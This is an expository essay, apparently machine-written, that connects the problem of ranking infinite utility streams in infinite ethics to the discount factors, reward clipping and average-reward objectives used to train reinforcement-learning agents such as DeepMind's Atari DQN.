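# How standard AI objective functions settle questions about infinite worlds

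## Infinite worlds and the sums that learning agents maximise

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds or futures containing infinite value. Many moral theories add up good and bad, but addition stops giving useful answers when there are infinitely many values to add. Reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time, has the same problem. If the agent may go on forever, its total reward can be infinite whatever it does, so the goal of maximising total reward no longer determines what it should do.

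Philosophers can leave open the question of how to compare infinite worlds, but engineers can't, because a learning program needs an objective that gives definite answers. They make the sums it maximises finite with discounts, time limits, averages and caps. They usually do this for mathematical or practical reasons, but each device also amounts to a way of ranking infinite futures.

### Why adding fails

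Suppose an immortal person could have either two units of well-being every day or one. A utility stream is an endless list of values, one for each time (or each person), so the two lives are the streams (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...). *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) uses this pair as its simplest case. Most people would choose the first life, but the running totals, 2, 4, 6, ... and 1, 2, 3, ..., both grow past every finite number, so both sums are infinite. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, the two sums are also equal, because doubling an infinite quantity does not make it larger.

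Bostrom applied this to the choice between actions. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many lives, experiences or societies with at least some fixed positive value, and infinitely many with negative value of at least that size. A person can only add or remove a finite amount of value, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. A theory that judges acts by the total must therefore count them all as equal, even ending world hunger and causing a famine. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Using averages instead doesn't help, because a finite change can't shift the average of an infinite population either.

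Doubting that the universe is infinite does not help either. The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite total contributes an infinite amount, whichever act one chooses. Only a probability of exactly zero avoids this. But Bayes's rule multiplies the starting probability by the weight of the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever astronomers find. Bostrom takes recent cosmology to favour an infinite universe, though he calls its conclusions tentative.

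A good reply to the paralysis argument is to count only the difference an act makes, not the total. Saving ten lives adds ten lives, however many others there are. This works for every choice whose effects are finite, but it can fail when two options differ at infinitely many times. For example, the differences between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and that series has no ordinary sum. An agent that acts forever can easily face such a choice.

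The alternative is to compare streams directly. Bostrom reports a proposal by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, who rank one stream above another if its total is higher over every large enough finite collection of days. Their rule puts (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 3, 1, 1, ...), since the 3 makes up for only one of the days with a 1. It cannot rank (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) against (4, 0, 4, 0, ...), because each is better on infinitely many days. To rank that pair, Vallentyne and Kagan use the natural order of the days. The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, ... and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, ..., and the first stream stays ahead from the fourth day on. The engineer's problem is somewhat easier than the philosopher's, because a learning agent's rewards come in a natural order and people do not.

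### Four principles

Much of the formal work on ranking streams comes from economists, who usually treat each entry as the well-being of one generation. The discussion below relies mainly on four principles.

The Pareto principle ranks one stream above another if it is better at some time and worse at none. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) must rank above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), even though only the first entry differs.

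Finite anonymity is the principle that swapping the values at two times, or rearranging the values at finitely many, doesn't change how good a stream is. So (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 5, 1, 1, ...) are equally good. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, uses two repeating patterns to show why the principle is restricted to finitely many times. In the first stream, 99 generations in every hundred have a 1 and the last has a 0. In the second, the first generation in every hundred has a 1 and the other 99 have a 0. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so rearranging infinitely many values can turn one into the other. If all rearrangements were allowed, the streams would have to count as equally good, although 98 generations in every hundred are better off in the first and none is worse off.

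Stationarity is the principle that putting the same first value before two streams leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, (2, 2, 2, ...) ranks above (1, 1, 1, ...) if and only if (5, 2, 2, ...) ranks above (5, 1, 1, ...). A planner who satisfies stationarity can ignore a first period in which both options have the same value and compare the rest as though it started now.

A ranking of streams is complete if it ranks every pair. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), a complete ranking must place one above the other or rank them equal. Pareto and finite anonymity together don't settle this pair, because neither stream is at least as good as the other at every position, and no finite number of swaps changes that.

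Lauwers shows that treating that pair as equal leads to a contradiction if we also accept stationarity and Pareto. Suppose we extend anonymity to allow swaps inside every block of a fixed length, so that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) equals (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The stream (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differs from (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) only by a swap of the first two entries, so it is equal to both. Since (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) both begin with 0, stationarity lets us delete that entry from each. This leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) equal to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and therefore equal to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). But (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) at the first time and the same everywhere else, so by Pareto it must rank higher, which contradicts their equality.

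Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity are compatible. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) lists three ranking rules that satisfy them all. One is the overtaking rule, which compares running totals as the time horizon grows. It leaves some pairs unranked, and problems arise when completeness is also required.

### The impossibility results

The economist Peter Diamond published the classic result in 1965. He considered complete rankings of streams with values between 0 and 1, and required them to be continuous, meaning that a change that is tiny at every time should not move a stream drastically in the ranking. As Lauwers states the theorem, no complete ranking satisfies Pareto, finite anonymity and this form of continuity. Continuity is the assumption most open to challenge, because it depends on how one measures the distance between two streams. Lauwers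 points out that on some measures every ranking is continuous, so the requirement rules nothing out.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra replaced continuity with the requirement that a function W give each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. They proved that no such function satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity.

A short argument using only streams of 0s and 1s shows why. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at place n if qₙ is smaller than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Pareto, W gives y(r) a higher number than x(r), so r has an interval on the number line from W(x(r)) to W(y(r)). For any larger number s between 0 and 1, x(s) has every 1 that x(r) has and infinitely many more, while y(r) has just one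 more. W therefore gives x(s) a higher number than y(r), by Pareto and, if necessary, a swap of two entries in y(r), which finite anonymity permits. So the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has a separate interval, and each interval contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking does exist if it does not have to be continuous or represented by numbers. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that a selection from infinitely many sets exists without giving a rule for making it, so the proof does not show what the ranking looks like. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this limitation extends beyond Svensson's method. Any complete ranking of streams of values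 between 0 and 1 that satisfies finite anonymity and even a weak form of Pareto is non-measurable. Roughly, if someone draws two streams at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second is undefined.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when every entry is 0 or 1 and the full Pareto principle holds. Suppose the ranking is measurable, and two streams are filled in by tossing a fair coin for every entry. Whether the first stream beats the second does not depend on any finite number of swaps, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law the probability that it does is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream beats the first with the same probability. Both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0, and two random streams almost surely tie. Some stream therefore ties with almost all others. Flipping the first entry of each of those others changes no probabilities, because the coin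 is fair, so almost all of the flipped streams tie with that same stream too. Almost every stream would then tie with its own flipped version. The Pareto principle rules out such ties, so the ranking cannot be measurable.

Zame also claimed, in a preliminary theorem, that any rule, measurable or not, that treats times equally leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, show that this is false by describing a ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity and strictly ranks almost every pair. The faulty step is valid if measurability is assumed, as it is in Zame's other proofs, so his main results still hold.

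It follows that the existence of such a ranking can be neither proved nor disproved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual basis of mathematics, together with the axiom of dependent choice. Zame considers dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice, sufficient for nearly all of formal economics. It also follows that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a definite ranking and prove that it has the required properties.

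Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He proved that any complete ranking with Pareto and finite anonymity would yield a non-Ramsey set, which cannot be obtained without the axiom of choice. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. The working paper (Lauwers 2009) compares his assumptions with Zame's. All the results below assume finite anonymity and a transitive ranking (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c).

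| Result | Values allowed | Form of Pareto: a stream ranks higher if it is... | Further demand | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond 1965 | 0 to 1 | better at some time, worse at none | completeness, continuity | no such ranking |
| Basu and Mitra 2003 | two levels are enough | better at some time, worse at none | one real number per stream | no such function |
| Zame 2007 | 0 to 1 | better at every time | completeness | no explicit construction |
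| Zame 2007 | 0 and 1 only | better at some time, worse at none | completeness | no explicit construction |
| Lauwers 2010 | 0 and 1 only | better at infinitely many times, worse at none | completeness | no explicit construction |

An economist can perhaps accept a ranking that exists but that nobody can describe. Lauwers, in his survey, thinks even economists should not, because a question about what we owe the distant future should not have an answer that nobody can state. A machine's objective, however, has to be written as a program. Any ranking that a program computes by reading further and further along two streams is measurable, so Zame's theorem excludes it.

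### The return of a learning agent

The standard model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to its next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a starting state, a policy produces an infinite sequence of expected rewards, which is effectively a utility stream.

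The return is the single number that a learning agent maximises, built from its rewards over time. In the most familiar version it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + ...

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. Jonsson describes the discounted problem as well understood, with efficient algorithms for solving it. With γ equal to 1, so that nothing shrinks, he notes that the total value of a policy is typically infinite, and it is no longer clear what maximising it would mean.

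A factory controller might have two settings, one that gives a reward of 1 at each step and one that gives 2. Running the better setting for ever produces the rewards (2, 2, 2, ...), and running the worse one produces (1, 1, 1, ...). A third policy might idle for a million steps at no reward before switching to the better setting. Without discounting, all three returns are infinite, so an agent that compares only returns has no reason to prefer any of the policies. Limiting the reward per step doesn't help, because these rewards never exceed 2 and their sums still diverge.

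This is the same mathematics as in the ethical problem. Jonsson notes that the rewards in an MDP can represent either payouts to one long-lived consumer or the utilities of future generations, and that fairness has traditionally ruled out discounting in the second case. Zame notes that an agent who always prefers more and doesn't care in which order finitely many payoffs arrive has to meet exactly the conditions of Pareto and finite anonymity.

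So the theorems apply to artificial agents, and Basu and Mitra's applies most directly, because a return is a real number assigned to a stream. No return defined on all infinite streams can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. A designer who wants one number to maximise therefore has to give up part of at least one of these conditions.

Jonsson considers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and policies that always take the same action in the same state. These policies generate streams that consist of a repeating pattern plus a part that shrinks towards zero, and a complete ranking of such streams can satisfy both principles. The impossibility results depend on requiring the ranking to cover every stream, including those with no pattern. Whether that requirement is fair depends on how much of the world one expects an agent's objective to cover.

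### Implicit resolutions

An implicit resolution is an answer to a question about infinite worlds that follows from an objective function chosen for some other reason. For example, a designer might set γ to one half so that the sums converge. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) then has a return of 4 and (1, 1, 1, ...) a return of 2, so the first stream ranks higher, as it should. But (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) is worth half as much as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), which violates finite anonymity. The designer has therefore taken a side in the conflict between Diamond's principles, perhaps without knowing about it.

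Bostrom's analysis of moral theories helps to show which parts of an agent's objective settle questions about infinite worlds. He divides a theory that adds up value into a value rule (what is good, and how good), a domain rule (which parts of the world to count), an aggregation rule (how to combine them) and a selection rule (how to choose an act based on the result). The corresponding parts of an agent's objective are the reward function, the steps that count towards the return, the formula that combines their rewards, and the instruction to maximise the return's expected value. Changing any of the last three can make an infinite problem finite.

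Designers also have a freedom that Bostrom denies to the moral theorist. A person who hears Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly cost, can reply that they do not want heaven infinitely much. Someone who believes that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts cannot give this reply about an infinite world. Mathematically, a designer can write an objective that gives an endless paradise a score of 10. The drawback lies in the resulting rankings, and it matters only if one reads reward as a measure of what is good. A reward function for a factory controller may leave out nearly everything that matters morally, in which case its treatment of endless reward streams settles little beyond questions about factory output.

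The research has not stood still since these theorems. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey overtaking rules, averaging rules, rules based on enlarged number systems and rules that look to the worst off. Several of these have close relatives among the objectives of learning agents. Five questions bring out what any such objective implies:

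1. Does it rank all streams? An objective might, for example, give no number to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), or fail to compare it with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
2. Do finite improvements count? If (1000, 1, 1, 1, ...) is no better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), then a form of infinitarian paralysis has returned.
3. Do all times count equally? The test is to move a single reward from the first step to the thousandth and see whether the value changes.
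4. Does the endless tail count? Compare a thousand 1s followed by 0s for ever with a thousand 1s followed by 1s for ever.
5. What happens when the stakes have no upper limit? With γ at one half, the stream (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) contributes 1 at every step, and the discounted sum is infinite after all. Even where every sum stays finite, a tiny chance of an enormous one may come to govern everything the agent does.

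## Discounting and clipped rewards in the Atari game agents

In 2013 a team at the AI company DeepMind built the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play video games on the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1980s. It started without the rules and learned by playing, using only the picture on the screen, changes in the score, the available joystick moves and a signal when the game was over. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported that DQN beat every earlier learning method on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. A second version played 49 games in 2015, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a later system had succeeded at 57 by 2020.

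DQN's objective combines two common defaults, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Together these settings give every infinite stream of rewards a finite value, so the objective ranks all such streams.

### What the designers chose, and why

The reward at each step is the change in the game's score. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive change with 1 and every negative change with −1, a procedure called reward clipping. They did this because scores differ enormously between games. Their human expert scored 31 on Breakout and 28,010 on Seaquest. A network learns by correcting its predictions, and large rewards produce large corrections, so clipping made it easier to use one learning rate (the setting for how strongly each error changes the network) for all the games. They acknowledged that clipping also prevents the agent from distinguishing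 a large reward from a small one.

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) gives less attention to discounting than to clipping. It calls discounting "the standard assumption" and gives no value for γ; the value 0.99 comes from the 2015 version. The sums would have been finite without a discount, because the paper also assumes that every game ends after finitely many steps. The designers measured the agent's performance by its average total score, with no clipping or discounting, so late points counted as much as early ones. The discount and the clip were therefore training devices, and the objective they produced differed from the one the designers cared about.

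The pace of decisions also matters. The console shows 60 frames per second. The agent chose a new action on every fourth frame, or 15 times per second, and repeated it in between, which saved computing time. The lasers in Space Invaders blink and were invisible to an agent that looked only at every fourth frame, so for that game the agent chose an action on every third frame, or 20 times per second.

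The same two assumptions are common in theoretical work. For example, *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant discount factor.

### Why every return is finite

Suppose the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its return is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + ...

If the reward is 1 at every step, the first n discounted rewards add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). When γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the sum approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Because clipped rewards lie between −1 and 1, their discounted sum at this γ always lies between −100 and 100.

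Discounting alone does not guarantee a finite return. If rewards grow by 2 per cent at each step and the discount is only 1 per cent per step, the discounted sum is infinite. Clipping prevents this by capping each reward at 1, however large it was. It turns (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) into (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), which has a discounted return of 100.

The objective therefore treats an endlessly doubling score as no better than a steady one. If we apply the Pareto principle to the game's own points, clipping violates it, because the doubling stream is equal at the first step and better at every later one. In ordinary play too, the agent gets a reward of 1 for hitting a target whether it is worth 10 points or 200, so the objective ranks hitting two 10-point targets above hitting one 200-point target. From here on, the streams consist of clipped rewards.

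Discounting also makes learning easier. DQN learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The correct numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation]

Here r is the immediate reward. A program can start with arbitrary guesses, put them into the right-hand side, and use the results as its new guesses. Consider a world with one situation, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. The equation becomes Q = 1 + 0.99Q, whose solution is 100. Starting from a guess of 0, the program gets 1, then 1.99, then about 2.97. Its error shrinks by 1 per cent each time, from 100 to 99 to 98.01. If γ were 1, the equation would be Q = 1 + Q, which has no finite solution.

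The general argument is similar. If two sets of guesses differ by at most D everywhere, we can update both and compare the results. Both updates use the same rewards, so the rewards cancel. The highest values available in the next situation differ by at most D, and averaging over possible next situations can't increase that difference. Discounting multiplies the difference by γ = 0.99, so the new guesses differ by at most 0.99D. Repeating the update shrinks the difference towards zero, so every starting point leads to the same values.

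This proof assumes that the program stores a separate number for each situation and action. DQN instead uses a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others. Mnih and colleagues note that their method has no theoretical guarantee of convergence, although they saw no divergence in their experiments.

### The effective horizon

The total weight of all future steps is 1/(1 − γ), and the weight of everything after the first n steps is γⁿ/(1 − γ). The share that remains after n steps is therefore γⁿ. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which this share has fallen to one half. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives

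n = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is 0.6931/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 15 decisions per second, half of the agent's concern for its entire future falls within the next 4.6 seconds. (Many theorists, including those behind the 2023 paper above, use "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. About 37 per cent of the weight remains at that point.)

Suppose the agent must choose between two futures. In the first, it gets a reward of 0.01 immediately and nothing afterwards. In the second, it gets nothing for 917 steps, which last 61 seconds at DQN's pace, and then the maximum reward of 1 at every step for ever. Discounting makes the second future worth 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or about 0.0099, so the agent takes the 0.01.

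A reward of 0.01 can't occur in DQN, because clipping sets every positive reward to 1. An immediate reward of 1 outweighs an endless future of rewards if that future starts at least 459 steps later, which is only about 31 seconds.

None of this prevents the agent from playing well when good play is rewarded quickly, but it may matter in slower games. Mnih and colleagues found that their agent was far below human level on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they attributed to these games requiring strategies that extend over long periods. They did not test whether a longer horizon would have helped, and a network might fail at such games for other reasons, such as difficulty discovering the right strategy.

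### Which principles hold

Discounting with clipped rewards satisfies three of the four principles for ranking streams.

Completeness holds because every stream has a finite return, so any two streams can be compared. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has a return of about 50.25 and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) about 49.75, so the agent prefers the first, whose rewards come earlier. Pareto holds because every step has some positive weight, so an improvement at any step raises the return. Finite improvements therefore make a difference, and infinitarian paralysis doesn't arise. Stationarity holds because putting the same reward c before two streams changes each return from G to c + γG, which keeps them in the same order.

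Discounting violates finite anonymity, because a single reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.99 at the second and about 0.00004 at the thousandth. Basu and Mitra's theorem makes some violation of this kind unavoidable, but it doesn't require one this large or determine which times should count for less.

The infinite run of later rewards also counts for very little. A thousand 1s followed by 0s for ever are worth 99.996, while 1s for ever are worth 100. Whenever the agent prefers one future to another, there is a time after which nothing can reverse its preference. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this property the dictatorship of the present. Suppose that one future has a return one point higher than another. Rewards after the first 597 steps add or subtract at most 0.248 in each future. Even if every later reward changed from 1 to −1 in the better future and from −1 to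 1 in the worse one, the gap would shrink by only 0.99, so the first 597 steps, or 40 seconds, determine which future the agent prefers.

The property does not depend on the choice of 0.99. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that if utilities are bounded and every generation's utility has a positive weight in an infinite weighted sum, the utilities of some finite number of early generations determine the outcome. Raising γ increases that number, but it stays finite as long as γ is below 1.

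Chichilnisky's alternative, as Pitis describes it, requires the objective to depend on both finite stretches of generations and infinite averages. One such objective, for instance, adds the long-run average reward to the discounted sum. An agent with that objective would wait out the minute, because endless rewards of 1 average 1, while a single reward of 0.01 averages 0 over an infinite future. The objective would still violate finite anonymity, since moving one reward later lowers the discounted sum without changing the average.

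### The length of a step

The discount applies per step, so how much the agent discounts a reward one minute away depends on how long its designers make each step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) compares this to interest rates, which are higher per year than per month. The following figures all use γ = 0.99.

| Length of one step | Half of the weight lies within | 0.01 now beats the maximum reward for ever if that starts after |
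|---|---|---|
| 1/60 second (every frame) | 1.1 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1/20 second (Space Invaders, 2013) | 3.4 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 1/15 second (the other games) | 4.6 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 1 day | 69 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 69 years | 917 years |

Changing the length of the time step can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose it can take one point now or wait four seconds for two points in quick succession. At 15 decisions per second, the two later points come after 60 and 61 steps and are together worth 1.09, so the agent waits. At 20 decisions per second, they come after 80 and 81 steps and are worth 0.89, so it takes the one point. If γ is the same in both cases, shortening the step so that the agent can see blinking lasers also makes it less patient.

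Designers can correct for this. An agent that acts on every frame would need a γ of about 0.9975 to discount rewards at the same rate per second as DQN, which makes 15 decisions per second. But the correction only preserves the designers' existing preference about time. They still have to decide what that preference should be, and small differences in γ have large effects. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10 per cent.

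### Koopmans's argument for discounting

Discounting is convenient, but one can still ask whether it is correct. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans became the first to derive discounted utility from general principles, one of which was stationarity.

If the value of a stream is a weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, stationarity requires each weight to be the same multiple γ of the one before. When two streams begin with the same value, their ranking depends on the later values, which have weights w₂, w₃, w₄, .... Under stationarity, these weights must rank the remainders exactly as w₁, w₂, w₃, ... would, which is possible only if w₂, w₃, w₄, ... are a constant multiple of w₁, w₂, w₃, .... This multiple, γ, has to be below 1, or the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) would have an infinite value. Other patterns of weights are possible without stationarity, and *Time Consistent Discounting*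 (2011) even allows weights with an infinite total.

This is a good argument for making discounting geometric if one wants a weighted sum that is finite for every bounded stream, but it gives little reason to care less about later times. Someone who thinks that all times matter equally will reject the requirement that every stream have a numerical value, and can turn to the overtaking rule, which keeps stationarity without discounting. The designer of a program has a practical reason to insist on a number, but that reason has no bearing on the value of the future. The axioms also don't determine the value of γ.

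Pitis has further doubts about applying such derivations to learning agents. Most of the derivations assume that outcomes are certain, but the outcomes agents face depend partly on chance. They also rule out some ways in which the value of an event can depend on what happens at other times. For example, a second identical meal an hour after the first may be worth much less, and adding up separate values for each hour doesn't account for this.

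### Discounting as a chance of ending

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, gives three readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps the infinite sum bounded. The mathematical trick gives no reason to think later rewards matter less. An interest rate makes sense for money, which people can invest, but an agent can't invest a point in Breakout and collect more points later.

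The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the world continues after each step. An agent that doesn't discount would then receive the first reward with certainty, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., which is the discounted return.

However, the two readings have very different implications for value. An agent that expects the world to end would value a reward in the thousandth step as much as one now, but thinks the thousandth step probably won't happen. Among worlds that last equally long, it is indifferent to moving rewards between times, as finite anonymity requires.

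Whether the probability reading is correct also depends on how long games last. With γ at 0.99 and 15 steps per second, it implies that the game has a 14 per cent chance of ending in any given second and lasts less than seven seconds on average. But Mnih and colleagues describe delays of thousands of steps between an action and its reward, and a game with a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step would hardly ever last that long. DQN also already accounts for the end of the game by counting no reward after the final step, so including the same risk in γ would count it twice.

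The best action also depends on how γ is interpreted. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step and can reduce the chance of ending from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent. If γ is the probability of continuing, this raises the expected total reward from 100 to 1,000, so it is well worth doing. If γ simply expresses a preference for earlier rewards, the agent cannot change it and so cannot make this gain.

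A constant chance of ending also doesn't solve the problem of infinite worlds. It gives an endless future a probability of exactly zero, an approach Bostrom criticised. If the agent allows any chance that the world never ends, its expected undiscounted totals become infinite and the original problem returns.

### Whether the discount must be constant

If we accept discounting, we might still doubt that one constant γ can express every reasonable preference. Pitis tests this in the 2019 paper with an agent that walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time and can never climb back up. A designer assigns these values:

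- walking for ever on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0;
- starting on the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70;
- starting on the high path, jumping down one level at each step until the agent is on the low path is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

If the reward depends only on the agent's path and its move, no constant γ can produce these values, even though they look sensible. On the middle path, waiting one step gives the reward for that step plus γ times 80, and this must equal 70. The reward for a step on the middle path is therefore 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle-path reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path for ever must then be better than staying on the high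 path for ever, but the designer said the opposite. With γ at 0.9, for example, staying on the middle path for ever is worth −20 and staying on the high path for ever is worth −30.

Pitis then uses seven axioms about rational choice to derive a more flexible rule, in which the discount factor can depend on the situation and the action. Factors of 0.5 for a step on the high path, 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves reproduce all the designer's values. Some factors can exceed 1. In one variant the factor on the high path is 1.2, but at each step the agent has an even chance of slipping down to the middle path. Trying to stay up is worth 182.5. Staying up for ever would have infinite value, but as with the chance of ending, this causes no trouble because it has probability zero.

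The objection to a constant γ is serious for designers who want an agent's objective to represent human preferences in general, because real agents often have to settle for policies worse than the best one. Pitis proves that if a best policy exists then, for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy the best one and gives it the same value. A defender of constant discounting can cite this result and reply that the best policy is what matters. But that function may reverse the ranking of worse policies, as it does on the cliff.

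It does little to help the distant future, though. Under one of the seven axioms, called horizon continuity, the value of following a plan for n steps and then doing something else approaches the value of following the plan forever as n grows. So whatever the agent does after a late enough time makes almost no difference. Anyone who worries about the dictatorship of the present would reject this axiom, and Pitis's argument gives them no new reason to accept it.

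### What the reward hypothesis requires

The use of returns rests on the reward hypothesis, a broader claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If this is true, every goal may seem to come with a discount.

The claim has limits even for simple tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. For example, suppose an agent can take either of two actions in each of two situations, and the designer will accept any policy that takes a different action in each. No Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best ones.

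In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between finite histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did, and between gambles over them. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better) and continuity (if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B).

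Under the fifth axiom, if history A is better than history B and we put the same event before both, A must still be at least as good. The difference in value is multiplied by a factor γ, which can depend on the event and can be anything from 0 to 1. If γ may also exceed 1, the axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a form of stationarity that covers gambles.

The reward hypothesis requires something like stationarity but not discounting, because a γ of exactly 1 satisfies all five axioms. With that γ, the agent is indifferent to which of two histories is delayed.

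The five axioms apply only to finite histories, so Bowling and colleagues add a separate assumption to compare endless policies. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every length beyond some point, and they call this just one simple way to handle infinite sequences. With γ at 1, it is a version of the overtaking rule, and it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the running totals of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, ... and those of (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, .... The lead changes at every step, so the rule doesn't rank the two policies. A designer can get a ranking in such cases by lowering γ below 1, but the reward hypothesis gives no reason to prefer that ranking.

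A single γ is also hard to justify when an agent serves several people. Pitis proves in the 2023 paper that if people may discount at different rates, no Markov reward can in general combine their preferences so that the agent ranks options by expected value, is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are, and sticks to its plans. In one example, an agent adds up a desire to play, which has a γ of 0.5, and a desire to work, which has a γ of 0.9. It values playing today and working every day after that at 3.2, and working every day from today at 3.0, so it plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which it valued at only 1.0.

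## Agents that do not discount: average reward and its refinements

The Atari agents were trained on discounted rewards but judged by undiscounted scores. Some researchers want to drop discounting from the objective altogether, usually replacing it with average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. The millionth step then counts as much as the first, which removes the bias towards early rewards, but temporary gains and losses no longer affect the objective at all. Finer criteria avoid both problems, although they can't rank every pair of reward streams.

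### The case for average reward

Many tasks have no natural end, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff, Richard Sutton and colleagues give these examples and argue that discounting leaves a learning agent without a well-defined goal in such tasks.

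The argument depends on how researchers define the best policy. Under discounting, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return from any state. Such a policy exists if the program can store a separate choice for every state. In a large task it can't, so it uses a neural network or some other approximation, which can represent only some of the possible policies. One of these may have a higher return than another from some states and a lower return from others, so there may be no optimal policy among them.

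A designer can get a single number for each policy by weighting the states. One option is to count only the return from the starting state, but Naik and colleagues reply that a long-lived agent may never see that state again, so it deserves no special treatment. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it. With these weights, γ makes no difference. If we draw the agent's state at random according to those shares, its expected reward at every step is the average reward r̄, so its expected return is

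r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + ... = r̄/(1 − γ)

and a policy that maximises this for any γ also maximises r̄.

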